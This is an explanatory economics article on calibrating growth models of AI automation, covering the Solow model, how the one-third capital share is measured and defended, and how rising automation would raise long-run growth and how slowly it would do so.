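# Calibrating models of AI automation and growth: the one-third capital share and what it implies

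## The growth model and the numbers it needs

Growth models of AI automation are sets of equations that economists use to work out how fast an economy would grow if machines took over work that people now do. Most of them build on the neoclassical growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956. In that model, an economy produces output from capital and labour, saves part of the output, and turns the savings into more capital. To make a forecast, economists have to choose numbers for the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, the share of output that is saved, the rate at which machines wear out, and the initial growth rate of output. They call this step calibration.

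Two economists can agree that AI will automate most work and still predict very different growth, because they put different numbers into similar equations. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, and found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists' 80 percent ranges for growth in 2050 run from 1.0 to 7.0 percent a year if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The published forecasts collected in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement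 on AI and the Economy* (2026) add from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade.

Calibration doesn't explain all of that. Some of the surveyed economists expect slow adoption, wars or an ageing population, which a small growth model leaves out. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows the effect of calibration more clearly, because it runs one model twice with different numbers. With numbers based on the whole US private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. With numbers based on the computer industry, where automation has been fast, growth explodes (the growth rate rises without limit) and incomes become infinite around 2060.

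### Why the exponent on capital is also a share of income

The usual starting point is the Cobb–Douglas production function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas developed in the 1920s:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, L is the number of workers and K is the stock of reproducible capital, which is capital an economy can make more of, such as machines, buildings, software and chips. K excludes land. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, Solow assumed that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and noted that this amounts to assuming there is no scarce resource like land.

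The exponent α is the output elasticity of capital, so one percent more capital, with the same workers, gives about α percent more output. At the conventional value of one third, 10 percent more capital yields 3.2 percent more output, and each further increase of the same size adds less than the one before.

Economists can't observe the output elasticity of capital, α, directly, but under competition it equals capital's share of income, which national accounts measure. One more unit of capital adds α·Y/K to output, so a firm will rent another machine as long as the rent is below that amount. If a machine or a worker earns less than it adds, a rival firm will offer more, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The rent therefore settles at α·Y/K. Across all K units, the owners of capital receive αY, which is a share α of income, and workers receive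 the other 1 − α. Economists can therefore take the figure of one third from the income statistics and use it as the exponent α.

The step fails if competition is imperfect. Firms with market power pay capital and labour less than they add to output and keep the difference as profit, so the income statistics no longer measure the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti explicitly assume perfect competition and infer the elasticities from payments to capital and labour, which gives an average of 0.35 for capital in US private business since 1950.

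### What α means when machines take over tasks

So far α is just a number, and nothing in the equation explains why AI should change it. The economist Joseph Zeira supplied a reason in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out a stripped-down version in which output requires n different tasks:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ, where the exponents add up to 1

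A worker can produce one unit of any task. Once a machine exists for a task, one unit of capital can do the same. If machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest, output is highest when capital, K, is divided among the automated tasks in proportion to their exponents, and labor, L, is divided among the remaining tasks in the same way. Each automated task then gets a fixed fraction of K, so K appears in the product once for each automated task, raised to that task's exponent, and these exponents add. Up to a constant, output is therefore A · K^α · L^(1−α), where α is the sum of the automated tasks' exponents.

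Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and machines do three of them. Output is then proportional to K^0.3 · L^0.7, and the owners of capital receive 30 percent of income. If machines take over a fourth task, the exponent on K and the capital share both rise to 0.4. On this reading, a capital share of one third means that machines already do a third of the work, weighted by importance. Automation raises α, which also raises long-run growth. Under full automation, α = 1 and labour drops out of the equation.

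An invention has no effect until producers use it, and in Zeira's model they switch to machines only when wages are high enough to make the switch profitable. The Cobb–Douglas form also fixes the share of spending that goes to each task, however cheap the task becomes. This is a strong assumption, and Aghion and colleagues point out that it implies capital shares and growth rates should have risen throughout the twentieth century, when in fact both were fairly stable.

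### How capital builds up

The second half of the model is a piece of bookkeeping. Next year's capital is this year's capital, minus what wears out, plus what the economy invests:

K(next year) = K − δK + sY

Here δ is the depreciation rate and s is the saving rate. In a closed economy, saving equals investment. Solow assumed that s is constant, and Trammell and Korinek note that it has been roughly constant in developed countries for about the past century.

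Subtract K from both sides and divide by K, and the growth rate of capital comes out as s·Y/K − δ. On a steady path capital and output grow at the same rate, g. Setting g equal to s·Y/K − δ and rearranging gives the capital-output ratio:

K/Y = s / (g + δ)

Saving has to be large enough each year to replace the fraction δ of capital that wears out and to add a further fraction g, so that capital grows as fast as output.

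An economy that starts away from this path gradually returns to it. With s = 20 percent, δ = 5 percent and g = 3 percent, the formula gives a capital-output ratio of 2.5. If the ratio were only 2, investment would add 10 percent to the capital stock each year and 5 percent would wear out, so capital would grow by 5 percent, 2 points faster than g. With α = 1/3, output growth would rise by only a third as much, to about 3.7 percent. Because capital would grow faster than output, the ratio would rise towards 2.5.

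Solow's contribution was to let the capital-output ratio adjust. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), he recalled that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had already found nearly the same condition for steady growth, but had treated the saving rate, the growth rate and the capital-output ratio as unrelated constants, so that steady growth could happen only by luck. When the ratio can adjust, a higher saving rate makes an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. This result no longer holds once output can be produced without labour.

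The formula for K/Y does not include α, so an economist who knows the growth rate can calculate the steady capital-output ratio without knowing whether the capital share is 0.3 or 0.4.

### Which growth rate, and which output

The g in the formula is the growth rate of total output. New workers need machines too, so population growth uses up saving even when nobody is getting richer. Solow's first version had no technical progress. Total output eventually grew at the same rate as the labour force, so output per head settled at a constant.

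Forecasts of AI's effects often concern growth per person, or productivity, and the two are easy to mix up. With 2 percent growth per person and 1 percent population growth, g is 3 percent. Somebody who put the 2 percent into the formula by mistake would get a capital-output ratio about 14 percent too high. (Strictly, L counts workers and not people, so this sum also assumes that the same fraction of people work. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects a small fall in US labour force participation, from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036.)

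Output can be measured gross or net of depreciation, and the saving rate changes with the measure. This difference was central to a well-known dispute. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty used the formula K/Y = s/g, with no δ, and argued that slowing growth would make the ratio of wealth to income rise sharply. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, showed that his formula is correct if output and saving are both net. In the example above, K/Y is 2.5, so depreciation takes 12.5 percent of gross output. Of the 20 percent saved, 7.5 is left as net saving, out of a net output of 87.5, which makes the net saving rate about 8.6 percent. Dividing that by the growth rate of 3 percent gives a capital stock of 2.86 times net output, which is the same amount of capital as 2.5 times gross output.

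Holding the gross saving rate constant gives a different result from holding the net rate constant when growth changes. If the gross saving rate stays at 20 percent and growth falls to zero, K/Y rises from 2.5 to 4. If the net saving rate stays constant instead, the ratio of capital to net output goes to infinity. Krusell and Smith pointed out that this second case requires the economy to end up saving 100 percent of its GDP, which is hard to believe. So Piketty's dramatic result came from holding the net saving rate fixed. The choice also matters for AI, which may raise growth by much more than his exercise lowered it. From here on, output and saving are gross.

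### The base case

Kydland and Prescott (1994), in *The Computational Experiment*, compared calibrating a model with marking a thermometer. The maker puts it in ice water and marks 0, puts it in boiling water and marks 100, and trusts the readings in between because mercury expands almost linearly over that range. Likewise, an economist sets a model's numbers so that it gets roughly the right answer where the answer is already known. They distinguished this from estimation, which tries to measure a quantity for its own sake. The known answers all come from economies that rely on human workers, so applying the model to full automation means using it outside the range where it was calibrated. Kydland and Prescott thought that neoclassical growth theory works well for growth under reasonably stable institutions but "fails spectacularly" on economic development.

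The worked examples use the same base case as above, with a saving rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent a year, and total output growth of 3 percent, of which 2 points are growth per person and 1 point is population growth. The capital-output ratio is 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, so each unit of capital corresponds to 0.4 units of output a year. With α = 1/3, the gross return on capital is a third of 0.4, or 13.3 percent, which leaves 8.3 percent after depreciation. Capital growing at 3 percent contributes one point of output growth, labour growing at 1 percent contributes two thirds of a point, and TFP growth accounts for the remaining 1.3 points.

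Some of these numbers have close counterparts in published statistics. *Shares of gross domestic product*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, puts US gross private investment at 17.7 percent of GDP in 2025. That leaves out government investment, so 20 percent is a fair round figure for the whole economy, though Krusell and Smith use 26 percent in one of their examples. Output growth and population growth are measured too, and the base case looks dated here because its 3 percent fits the American economy of past decades better than today's. The Congressional Budget Office projects growth in potential output (what the economy can produce without overheating) of 2.1 percent a year for 2026–2030 and 1.8 percent for 2031–2036. Its report *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects average population growth of just 0.3 percent a year over the next decade.

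The depreciation rate, δ, is an inference. Krusell and Smith call 5 percent reasonable. Marginal Revolution's *Depreciating Capital* (2014) inferred a rate of 3.75 percent from a capital-output ratio of 4, and cited an American rate of 4.1 percent from the team behind the Penn World Table, an international data set. Statisticians estimate the capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting estimated depreciation, so a measured K/Y is not an independent check on δ. The elasticity α is inferred from income shares and the assumption of competition. The 13.3 percent return is uncertain because both α and K/Y are.

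This worked example changes one number at a time and keeps α at one third:

| Change from the base case | K/Y | Output per unit of capital | Gross return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 0.40 | 13.3% |
| Saving rate 17.7% | 2.21 | 0.45 | 15.1% |
| Saving rate 26% | 3.25 | 0.31 | 10.3% |
| Depreciation 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.36 | 11.8% |
| Total growth 1.8% | 2.94 | 0.34 | 11.3% |

The seriously proposed values differ only modestly, giving between 0.3 and 0.45 units of output per unit of capital. This ratio assumes workers are on hand to run the capital, so it doesn't measure what the same machines could produce alone. Changing α to 0.4 would leave the first two columns unchanged and raise the base-case return to 16 percent.

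## Where the one-third capital share comes from and what current data show

Published measures of capital's share of American income range from 18 to 47 percent. The lowest is an estimate for the 1990s that leaves out land and natural resources, and the highest counts everything that American businesses did not pay to workers in the third quarter of 2026. The choice matters because 10 percent more capital raises output by 1.7 percent if α is 0.18 and by 4.6 percent if α is 0.47. Much of the gap comes from definitions, few of which suit a growth model, where the share is used to calculate how much output would rise if the economy had more machines.

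### From one quarter to one third

In *A Theory of Production* (1928), Cobb and Douglas estimated an exponent of one quarter for capital, lower than one third, and three quarters for labour. They fitted their equation to American manufacturing data from 1899 to 1922, using one index for output, one for workers and one for machinery and buildings. They then found that workers had received close to three quarters of the value added in manufacturing. Twenty-four annual observations of series that all trended upwards are weak evidence for an exponent, but the match encouraged economists to infer exponents from income statistics. Gollin (2002), in *Getting Income Shares Right*, counts Cobb and Douglas among the first to notice that labour's share hardly moved when wages and other prices changed.

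The one-third figure comes from data on the wider economy. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Solow used an annual series for property's share of income in the American private non-farm economy. The share stayed between about 0.31 and 0.40 from 1909 to 1949.

The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor then made stable shares something that a growth theory had to explain. *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth* (1961) lists his "stylized facts", including that profits and wages keep steady shares of income as long as investment is a steady share of output. Kaldor thought neoclassical theory failed to explain these facts, but later economists mostly used them as a reason to choose the Cobb–Douglas function, a neoclassical production function with fixed shares.

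Economists never all used one-third, even for the United States. Cooley and Prescott (1995), in *Economic Growth and Business Cycles*, estimated a US capital share of 0.40 because they counted government capital and household durables such as cars as capital, and added an estimate of the income these would earn.

### Self-employment and the differences between countries

If every country has access to roughly the same technology, the exponents and the shares should be similar everywhere. For a long time the international data seemed to contradict this. In the United Nations accounts that Gollin used, employees received 5 percent of GDP in Ghana and 77 percent in Ukraine, and their share was generally much lower in poor countries than in rich ones.

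Gollin first checked whether employees' pay is a smaller share of output in poor countries because they have more farming, where that share is low. He recalculated the share for 41 countries as if each had the American mix of industries. Burkina Faso's share rose from 13 to 39 percent, but most countries' shares changed very little.

The bigger problem was self-employment. A farmer's or shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on land, tools and stock. The United Nations rules classify all of it as business income, so anyone who treats everything except employees' pay as capital income miscounts the farmer's labour income as capital income. In Ghana, Bangladesh and Nigeria, 75 to 80 percent of manufacturing workers were self-employed, compared with under 2 percent in the United States.

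Gollin tried three corrections:

| Treatment of self-employed income | US labour share, 1992 | What is left for capital | Average labour share across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay only, no correction | 0.604 | 0.396 | 0.472 |
| All of it goes to labour | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0.745 |
| Same split as the rest of the economy | 0.743 | 0.257 | 0.675 |
| Average employee's pay for every worker | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.654 |

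Counting all self-employment income as labour income overstates labour's share, because even poor self-employed people own some capital. Assigning the self-employed an average employee's pay works well only if they have about the same earning power as employees. The corrections also differ in their treatment of indirect taxes, such as sales taxes, which are unrelated to self-employment. Gollin excluded these taxes from total income when he reallocated business income, but included them when he imputed pay. Reasonable corrections therefore give a US capital share of anywhere from 23 to 34 percent in a single year, with the familiar one third at the top of that range.

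After correction, the link between a country's income and its labour share largely disappeared, and Gollin concluded that models with constant shares are reasonable for many purposes. Labour shares still varied across countries, however. Their standard deviation fell only from 0.137 to about 0.11, although the averages rose enough that the spread relative to the average fell by nearly half. Gollin thought the best method was the one Alwyn Young had used for East Asia, which imputes wages to self-employed people by industry, sex, age and education. Young's labour shares were 0.68 for South Korea and 0.63 for Hong Kong, but only 0.40 for Singapore.

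### The American figures for 2026

The labour share of 52.8 percent in recent headlines is for the second quarter of 2026. It comes from the September release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and was the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it is already out of date. In November the Bureau incorporated revised national accounts and reported 53.0 percent for the third quarter, again a record low. The revised index numbers imply about 53.4 percent for the second quarter, so the revision alone raised that quarter's figure by more than half a point.

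Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr still used 52.8 percent for the US labour share in a speech published on November 12. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), he said the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001 and fell especially fast over the past year. He added that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

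The bureau calculates this share by dividing workers' compensation by the output of nonfarm businesses, not by national income, despite the headline. Those businesses produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. The measure excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves. Compensation includes wages, benefits and employers' social insurance contributions, plus an estimate for the self-employed, who the bureau assumes earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. This assumption affects the share's trend as well as its level. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) traced about a third of the fall in the published share to how the bureau estimates self-employed people's pay.

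The remaining 47.0 percent includes profits, interest, rents and depreciation, as well as the surpluses of government enterprises and taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes. It isn't equal to α, because sales taxes are part of the price customers pay but aren't income from capital.

Jones and Tonetti use the bureau's productivity accounts for private business, which are closer to what the model requires. Their capital shares are 0.35 for 1950, 0.33 for 1975 and 2000, and 0.42 for 2023. By the headline measure, the non-labour share in 2023 was about 45 percent. Taxes probably explain most of the difference, since the productivity accounts leave out most production taxes, and removing taxes worth 6 percent of output from the headline measure would close the gap.

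Later data show the same rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports capital's contribution to growth in output per hour, which equals capital's share multiplied by the growth of capital per hour. Dividing that contribution by the growth of capital per hour gives a capital share of about 0.34 for 1990–2000 and 0.41 for 2019–2025, with rounding errors of two or three percentage points either way.

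Capital's share also varies widely between industries. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital receives 20 percent of income in retail, 41 percent in computers, 47 percent in software publishing and 57 percent in agriculture. Information technology's own share of private business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, so the rise in the total capital share did not go to computers themselves.

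If tasks work as in Zeira's model and markets are competitive, the rise in the capital share from 0.33 to 0.42 means that machines took over another 9 percent of all work, weighted by importance, in a little over two decades. But if firms merely gained market power, the share could have risen without any more tasks being automated. AI is an unlikely cause either way, because Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the record low came before the AI boom had begun to show. Growth did not speed up much either, since output per hour has risen by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

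### Land and housing

The model's K excludes land, but the bureau's capital measure includes it, so rent on land counts as capital income.

Valentinyi and Herrendorf (2008), in *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sectoral Level*, separated land from other capital for the United States. They used input–output tables for 1997, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace the price of final goods back to labour, land, structures and equipment. Capital including land received about 33 percent of income, with land accounting for about 5 percentage points and structures and equipment for the other 28.

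*The Marginal Product of Capital* (Caselli and Feyrer, 2007) gives a much lower figure. Caselli and Feyrer asked why more capital doesn't flow to poor countries, where it is scarce. For 53 countries in 1996, they took a capital share corrected for self-employment and divided it between reproducible capital and natural wealth (land and natural resources) in proportion to World Bank estimates of their values. In the United States, the total capital share was 26 percent, and the share for reproducible capital alone was 18 percent. Natural wealth is a larger part of the total in poor countries, so this correction reduced their estimated returns to capital the most. After Caselli and Feyrer also adjusted for the higher relative price of capital goods in poor countries, returns looked roughly equal across the world.

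That method works well for comparing countries, but it probably understates the American exponent because it assumes that a dollar of land and a dollar of machinery earn the same gross income. Machines wear out and land mostly doesn't, so a machine has to earn more before depreciation to be as good an investment. Suppose reproducible capital is worth 2.5 years' output, as in the base case, and natural wealth is worth 1.1 years' output, which matches the 18-to-8 split. Depreciation takes 12.5 percent of output, all of it from reproducible capital. If the other 13.5 points of capital income are divided in proportion to value, reproducible capital gets 9.4 of them, which brings its share to about 22 percent of output, up from 18. The starting figure of 26 percent is also at the low end, close to what Gollin got by assuming that self-employed income splits between labor and capital as other income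 does.

Housing also complicates the capital share, because national accountants treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves and count nearly all of this imputed rent as capital income. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) found that housing accounted for the entire long-run rise in capital's share, net of depreciation, in the large developed economies since 1948. In all other sectors combined, the share fell until the 1970s and then recovered.

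Rognlie's result is a strong reason not to use economy-wide capital income to measure automation, because that income can rise when housing becomes more expensive, even if no work has been automated. But it can't explain the recent American figures, because both the headline labour share and the series Jones and Tonetti use leave out owner-occupied homes. The productivity accounts do include housing that businesses rent out.

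### Depreciation and intellectual property

Capital's share is larger before depreciation than after it. In the base case, capital receives 33.3 percent of gross output, and depreciation takes 12.5 points of that. The remaining 20.8 points equal 23.8 percent of net output, which is 87.5 percent of gross output. The net share measures how much of the income available for consumption goes to owners. But the production function gives gross output, so α has to be the gross share.

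The capital share α can rise simply because capital wears out faster. When an economy replaces buildings with software, each dollar of capital must earn more gross income to cover depreciation, even if the capital's owners are no better off.

Changes in how the national accounts treat software and research have also lowered the measured labour share. American statisticians used to treat a firm's spending on both as a running cost, like electricity. They began to count software as investment in 1999, and research and artistic works in 2013. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and pays 65 to its workers, including 10 to scientists in its own laboratory. Once the research counts as investment, the laboratory has produced an asset worth 10, so value added rises to 110. Wages are still 65, and the labour share falls from 65 to 59 percent.

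Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) applied this reasoning to about 90 years of American accounts in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*. They found that the new treatment explains the entire fall in the labour share. When they removed it, the share had no trend.

They also noted that the accounts assign all the extra income to capital, though some of it may be pay. For example, a scientist who accepts a lower salary in return for shares in a start-up is working partly for a share of the firm's future profits. Their data also end before the recent drop in the labour share, which came long after both rule changes. By the bureau's index numbers, the nonfarm labour share fell from about 56.5 percent in 2017 to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

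How a growth model should treat software and research depends on what else is in its equations. Software belongs in K if it is part of the machinery that does the tasks, and investment in it must then also be included in Y. Research is harder to place because many models of AI already let it raise A, the level of technology, so counting its results as capital too would double count them. The amounts are large. In 2024, intellectual property contributed 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in business capital, including 0.7 from research and development.

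### Pure profit

Pure profit is what remains after a firm has paid its workers and covered the full cost of its capital, including the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Under perfect competition it is zero. The productivity accounts don't separate it out. The bureau sets total costs equal to output less most production taxes, so capital's share includes whatever firms earn from market power.

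In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) directly estimated what it would have cost American nonfinancial corporations to rent their capital between 1984 and 2014. He multiplied the value of the capital by a required rate of return based on bond yields, expected inflation and depreciation. This cost fell as a share of value added, by about as much as labour's share did. Pure profit rose by more than 12 percentage points of value added, offsetting both declines.

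In the base case, investors require a real return of 6 percent and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, so using capital for a year costs 11 percent of its value. Capital is worth 2.5 years' output, so this cost equals 27.5 percent of output. If workers receive 58 percent, as in Jones and Tonetti's data for 2023, 14.5 percent is left over.

Market power holds down payments to capital and labour in the same proportion, so calculating α requires scaling both shares up. With constant returns to scale, α is capital's share of total costs, 27.5/(27.5 + 58), or 0.32 rather than 0.275. The apparent capital share of 0.42 therefore falls back to about one third.

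The trouble with this method is that nobody observes the required return. In *Accounting for Factorless Income*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2019) showed that the leftover income is strongly negatively correlated with real interest rates. Low rates after the 1980s make profits look high, but the same calculation also gives high profits in the 1960s and 1970s, which doesn't fit steadily growing monopolies. They thought it more plausible that firms' true cost of capital differs from the cost implied by bond yields, and also considered whether firms own productive assets that are missing from the statistics.

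Recent corporate accounts seem to support Barkai's view more. Nonfinancial corporations have no self-employed workers or owner-occupied homes, which make the shares harder to measure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November figures, these firms' labour costs and non-labour costs (including depreciation, interest and production taxes) per unit of output each rose by 24 percent between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, while profits per unit rose by 94 percent. The index numbers imply that pre-tax profits rose from about 13 to 19 percent of the firms' value added. Not all of this is pure profit, because accounting profit includes a normal return to shareholders, and the latest quarter was exceptionally good (the figure for 2025 was about 17 percent). Still, if firms had automated by accumulating machinery, depreciation should have taken a growing share of value added, but the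 share going to non-labour costs, which include depreciation, fell slightly.

Labour's share has also fallen outside the United States. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Karabarbounis and Neiman collected accounts for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. They looked only at corporations, to avoid having to split self-employed people's income between labour and capital. Labour's share of corporate income fell from about 64 percent to 59 percent, and they attributed about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods. That explanation works only if capital replaces labour quite easily, and most other studies find that it doesn't.

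Economists still disagree about why the labor share has declined. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022), Grossman and Oberfield reviewed the proposed causes, including technology, trade, market power and weaker unions, and noted that the published estimates add up to many times the actual decline. Karabarbounis's review, *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), found that the US labor share in 2022 was at its lowest since the Great Depression.

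### Choosing a value for α

The closest match to the output elasticity of reproducible capital, α, is that capital's share of total costs, measured before subtracting depreciation and with land counted separately. No agency publishes this share, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. If labour costs 58 percent of output, land 5 percent and reproducible capital 27.5 percent (its rental cost at a required return of 6 percent), α is 27.5/(58 + 5 + 27.5), or 0.30. A required return of 4 percent gives 0.26, and 9 percent gives 0.36. The estimate combines a capital-output ratio for the whole economy with a labour share for private business, so the second decimal place means little.

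A lower capital share is also reasonable. Caselli and Feyrer's figure is 0.18, or about 0.22 with depreciation assigned to the capital that wears out. Self-employed people may also do more of their businesses' work than the official imputation assumes.

The main argument for a higher number is that the statistics miss or underprice some capital. If the leftover income is a return on unmeasured software, data and organisation, it belongs to reproducible capital, and subtracting only land from the 0.42 gives 0.37. Some economists also count education as capital. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, found that exponents of about one third each for physical and human capital best explained income differences between countries. But skills are no use without workers, so this broader figure doesn't suit a model in which machines replace people.

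One third is therefore still a defensible value for α, though partly by luck, because today's measured capital share is well above one third and removing land and pure profit brings it back down. The evidence gives much less support for raising α to 0.42 or 0.47 on the grounds that the labour share has hit a record low.

| Definition | US value | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the headline labour share, nonfarm business | 47% (third quarter of 2026) | How much of business output goes to anything except workers' pay? |
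| Capital share in the private business accounts, used by Jones and Tonetti | 42% (2023) | What is α if there is no pure profit and land counts as capital? |
| One minus labour share, with average pay for the self-employed, from Gollin | 34% (1992) | How do countries compare? |
| Structures and equipment without land, from Valentinyi and Herrendorf | 28% (1997) | What is α for reproducible capital under competition? |
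| Net capital share | 24% (worked example, α = 1/3) | How is income divided after replacing worn-out capital? |
| Reproducible capital by share of wealth, from Caselli and Feyrer | 18% (1996) | How do returns on capital differ between countries? |
| Reproducible capital's part of total costs | 26–36%, centred on 30% (worked example) | How much does output rise with more machines? |

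## Partial automation: how the capital share sets long-run growth and the speed of reaching it

In the Cobb–Douglas task model, automation raises long-run growth by raising the capital share, α, but it also lengthens the time the economy takes to reach the new growth rate. In the base case, a jump from α = 1/3 to α = 0.9 eventually raises total growth from 3 to about 14 percent a year, but twenty years after the jump, growth has reached only about 6 percent.

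Both results depend on the model's fixed spending shares, which imply that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ, a measure of how easily one task can replace another) is one. If tasks are harder to substitute for each other (σ < 1), automation need not raise the capital share.

### The multiplier on technical progress

In the Cobb–Douglas model, output grows at the rate of TFP growth, plus α times the growth of capital, plus 1 − α times the growth of labour. Setting capital growth equal to output growth, as on any steady path, and rearranging gives the formula that Aghion and colleagues use:

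long-run growth per person = TFP growth / (1 − α)

Better technology raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output. The new capital raises output again, by a fraction α of the first gain, and some of that goes into more capital. The total gain is 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) times the first gain.

With the base case's TFP growth of 1.33 percent and labour growth of 1 percent, the formula gives:

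| α | Multiplier | Growth per person | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.42 | 1.72 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.3% | 14.3% |

Most of the increase in long-run growth comes as α approaches one. Raising α from one third to one half adds 0.7 percentage points of growth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 would add 13. But if TFP growth is zero, long-run growth per person is zero for any α below one. Trammell and Korinek likewise argue that capital accumulation can't be the main driver of long-run growth as long as production needs workers.

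### Why today's capital share cancels

Economists usually infer TFP growth from observed growth, which is where the base case's 1.33 percent comes from. If α is 0.42 instead of one third, the same growth of 2 percent per person implies TFP growth of only 1.16 percent. A higher starting capital share therefore raises the multiplier on TFP growth but lowers the inferred TFP growth it applies to.

Now let machines take over a fraction u of the tasks that people still do. The human share of work falls from 1 − α to (1 − u)(1 − α). Dividing the inferred TFP growth by this new share gives:

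new growth per person = old growth per person / (1 − u)

The starting share cancels out, so automating half of the remaining human work doubles growth per person whether machines did 20 or 40 percent of all work beforehand. In the base case, going from α = 1/3 to 0.9 automates 85 percent of the remaining human work, which raises growth from 2 percent to 2/0.15 = 13.3 percent, as shown in the table. Latham-Proença (2026) uses similar reasoning in *Catch-up growth after AI*. His growth calculator doesn't require an estimate of how much work machines already do, because today's growth rate reflects it.

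The starting share no longer cancels out if a forecaster assumes that α will reach 0.9, rather than that machines will take over 85 percent of what people do now. A starting share of 0.42 instead of one third would then give long-run growth per person of 11.6 percent. The starting share also matters if the forecaster takes TFP growth from a separate source without checking it against observed growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, keeps the numbers consistent by pairing TFP growth of 1 percent with a labour share of 0.6, which gives growth per worker of 1.67 percent.

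Long-run growth depends on the starting growth rate. The Congressional Budget Office's projections for the early 2030s, of 1.8 percent total growth and 0.3 percent population growth, imply growth of about 1.5 percent per person. Automating 85 percent of human work would then raise total growth to 10.3 percent, instead of the base case's 14.3 percent. The factor 1/(1 − u) applies only to growth per person. Applying it to the base case's total growth of 3 percent would wrongly give 20 percent.

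### Progress that improves only workers

The multiplier depends on an assumption that past data can't easily test. Technical progress in the model raises A, so it improves machines and workers alike. Economists call this neutral progress. The alternative is labour-augmenting progress, which makes only workers more productive:

Y = K^α · (B · L)^(1−α)

While α stays at one third, output is the same whether B grows at 2 percent a year or A grows at 1.33 percent. The two cases differ once α rises. With labour-augmenting progress, long-run growth per person equals the growth rate of B, whatever α is. Automation makes the economy richer, but total growth eventually returns to 3 percent because there is less and less human work for progress to improve.

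Korinek and colleagues assume labour-augmenting progress. They note that letting progress improve capital too makes little difference by 2030, when their scenarios end, but would matter more over a longer period.

Latham-Proença's production function also includes labour-augmenting progress, but he doesn't derive growth rates from it. His calculator instead interpolates between 2 percent growth today and 18 percent under full automation, a benchmark he takes from other research. If machines take over half of the remaining human work, the calculator gives 7.7 percent growth, compared with 4 percent from the multiplier with neutral progress and 2 percent in the long run with labour-augmenting progress. He acknowledges that his figure describes the transition he models, not a steady long-run path.

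Neutral progress seems the better assumption for AI, since computers have improved much faster than workers. Still, the tenfold multiplier at α = 0.9 depends partly on an assumption about how quickly machines will keep improving once they do most of the work, and we can't infer that rate from a capital share.

### Why the transition is slow

Suppose α jumps overnight from one third to a new value α'. For now, leave out any immediate gain from replacing expensive workers with cheap machines, so that output is the same the day after as the day before. Capital still grows at 3 percent at first, because investment is still 8 percent of the capital stock and 5 percent still wears out. Output growth is a weighted average of capital growth and the new long-run growth rate of total output, g*:

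output growth = α' × capital growth + (1 − α') × g*

With α' = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 14.3, or 4.1 percent. Output now grows faster than capital, so each year's investment is a slightly larger fraction of the capital stock, and capital growth picks up. Subtracting capital growth from both sides, and using the fact that capital grows at s·Y/K − δ, gives:

growth rate of Y/K = (1 − α') × (g* + δ − s·Y/K)

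This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

Y/K after t years = (Y/K)* / (1 + c · e^(−rt)), with r = (1 − α')(g* + δ)

Here (Y/K)* is the long-run ratio, (g* + δ)/s, and c is the long-run ratio divided by the starting ratio, minus 1. In the example, output per unit of capital must rise from 0.40 to 0.97. Mukoyama (2020), in *An Analytical Solution for the Solow Model*, points out that in the exact solution the economy gets ever closer to its steady state but doesn't reach it in finite time.

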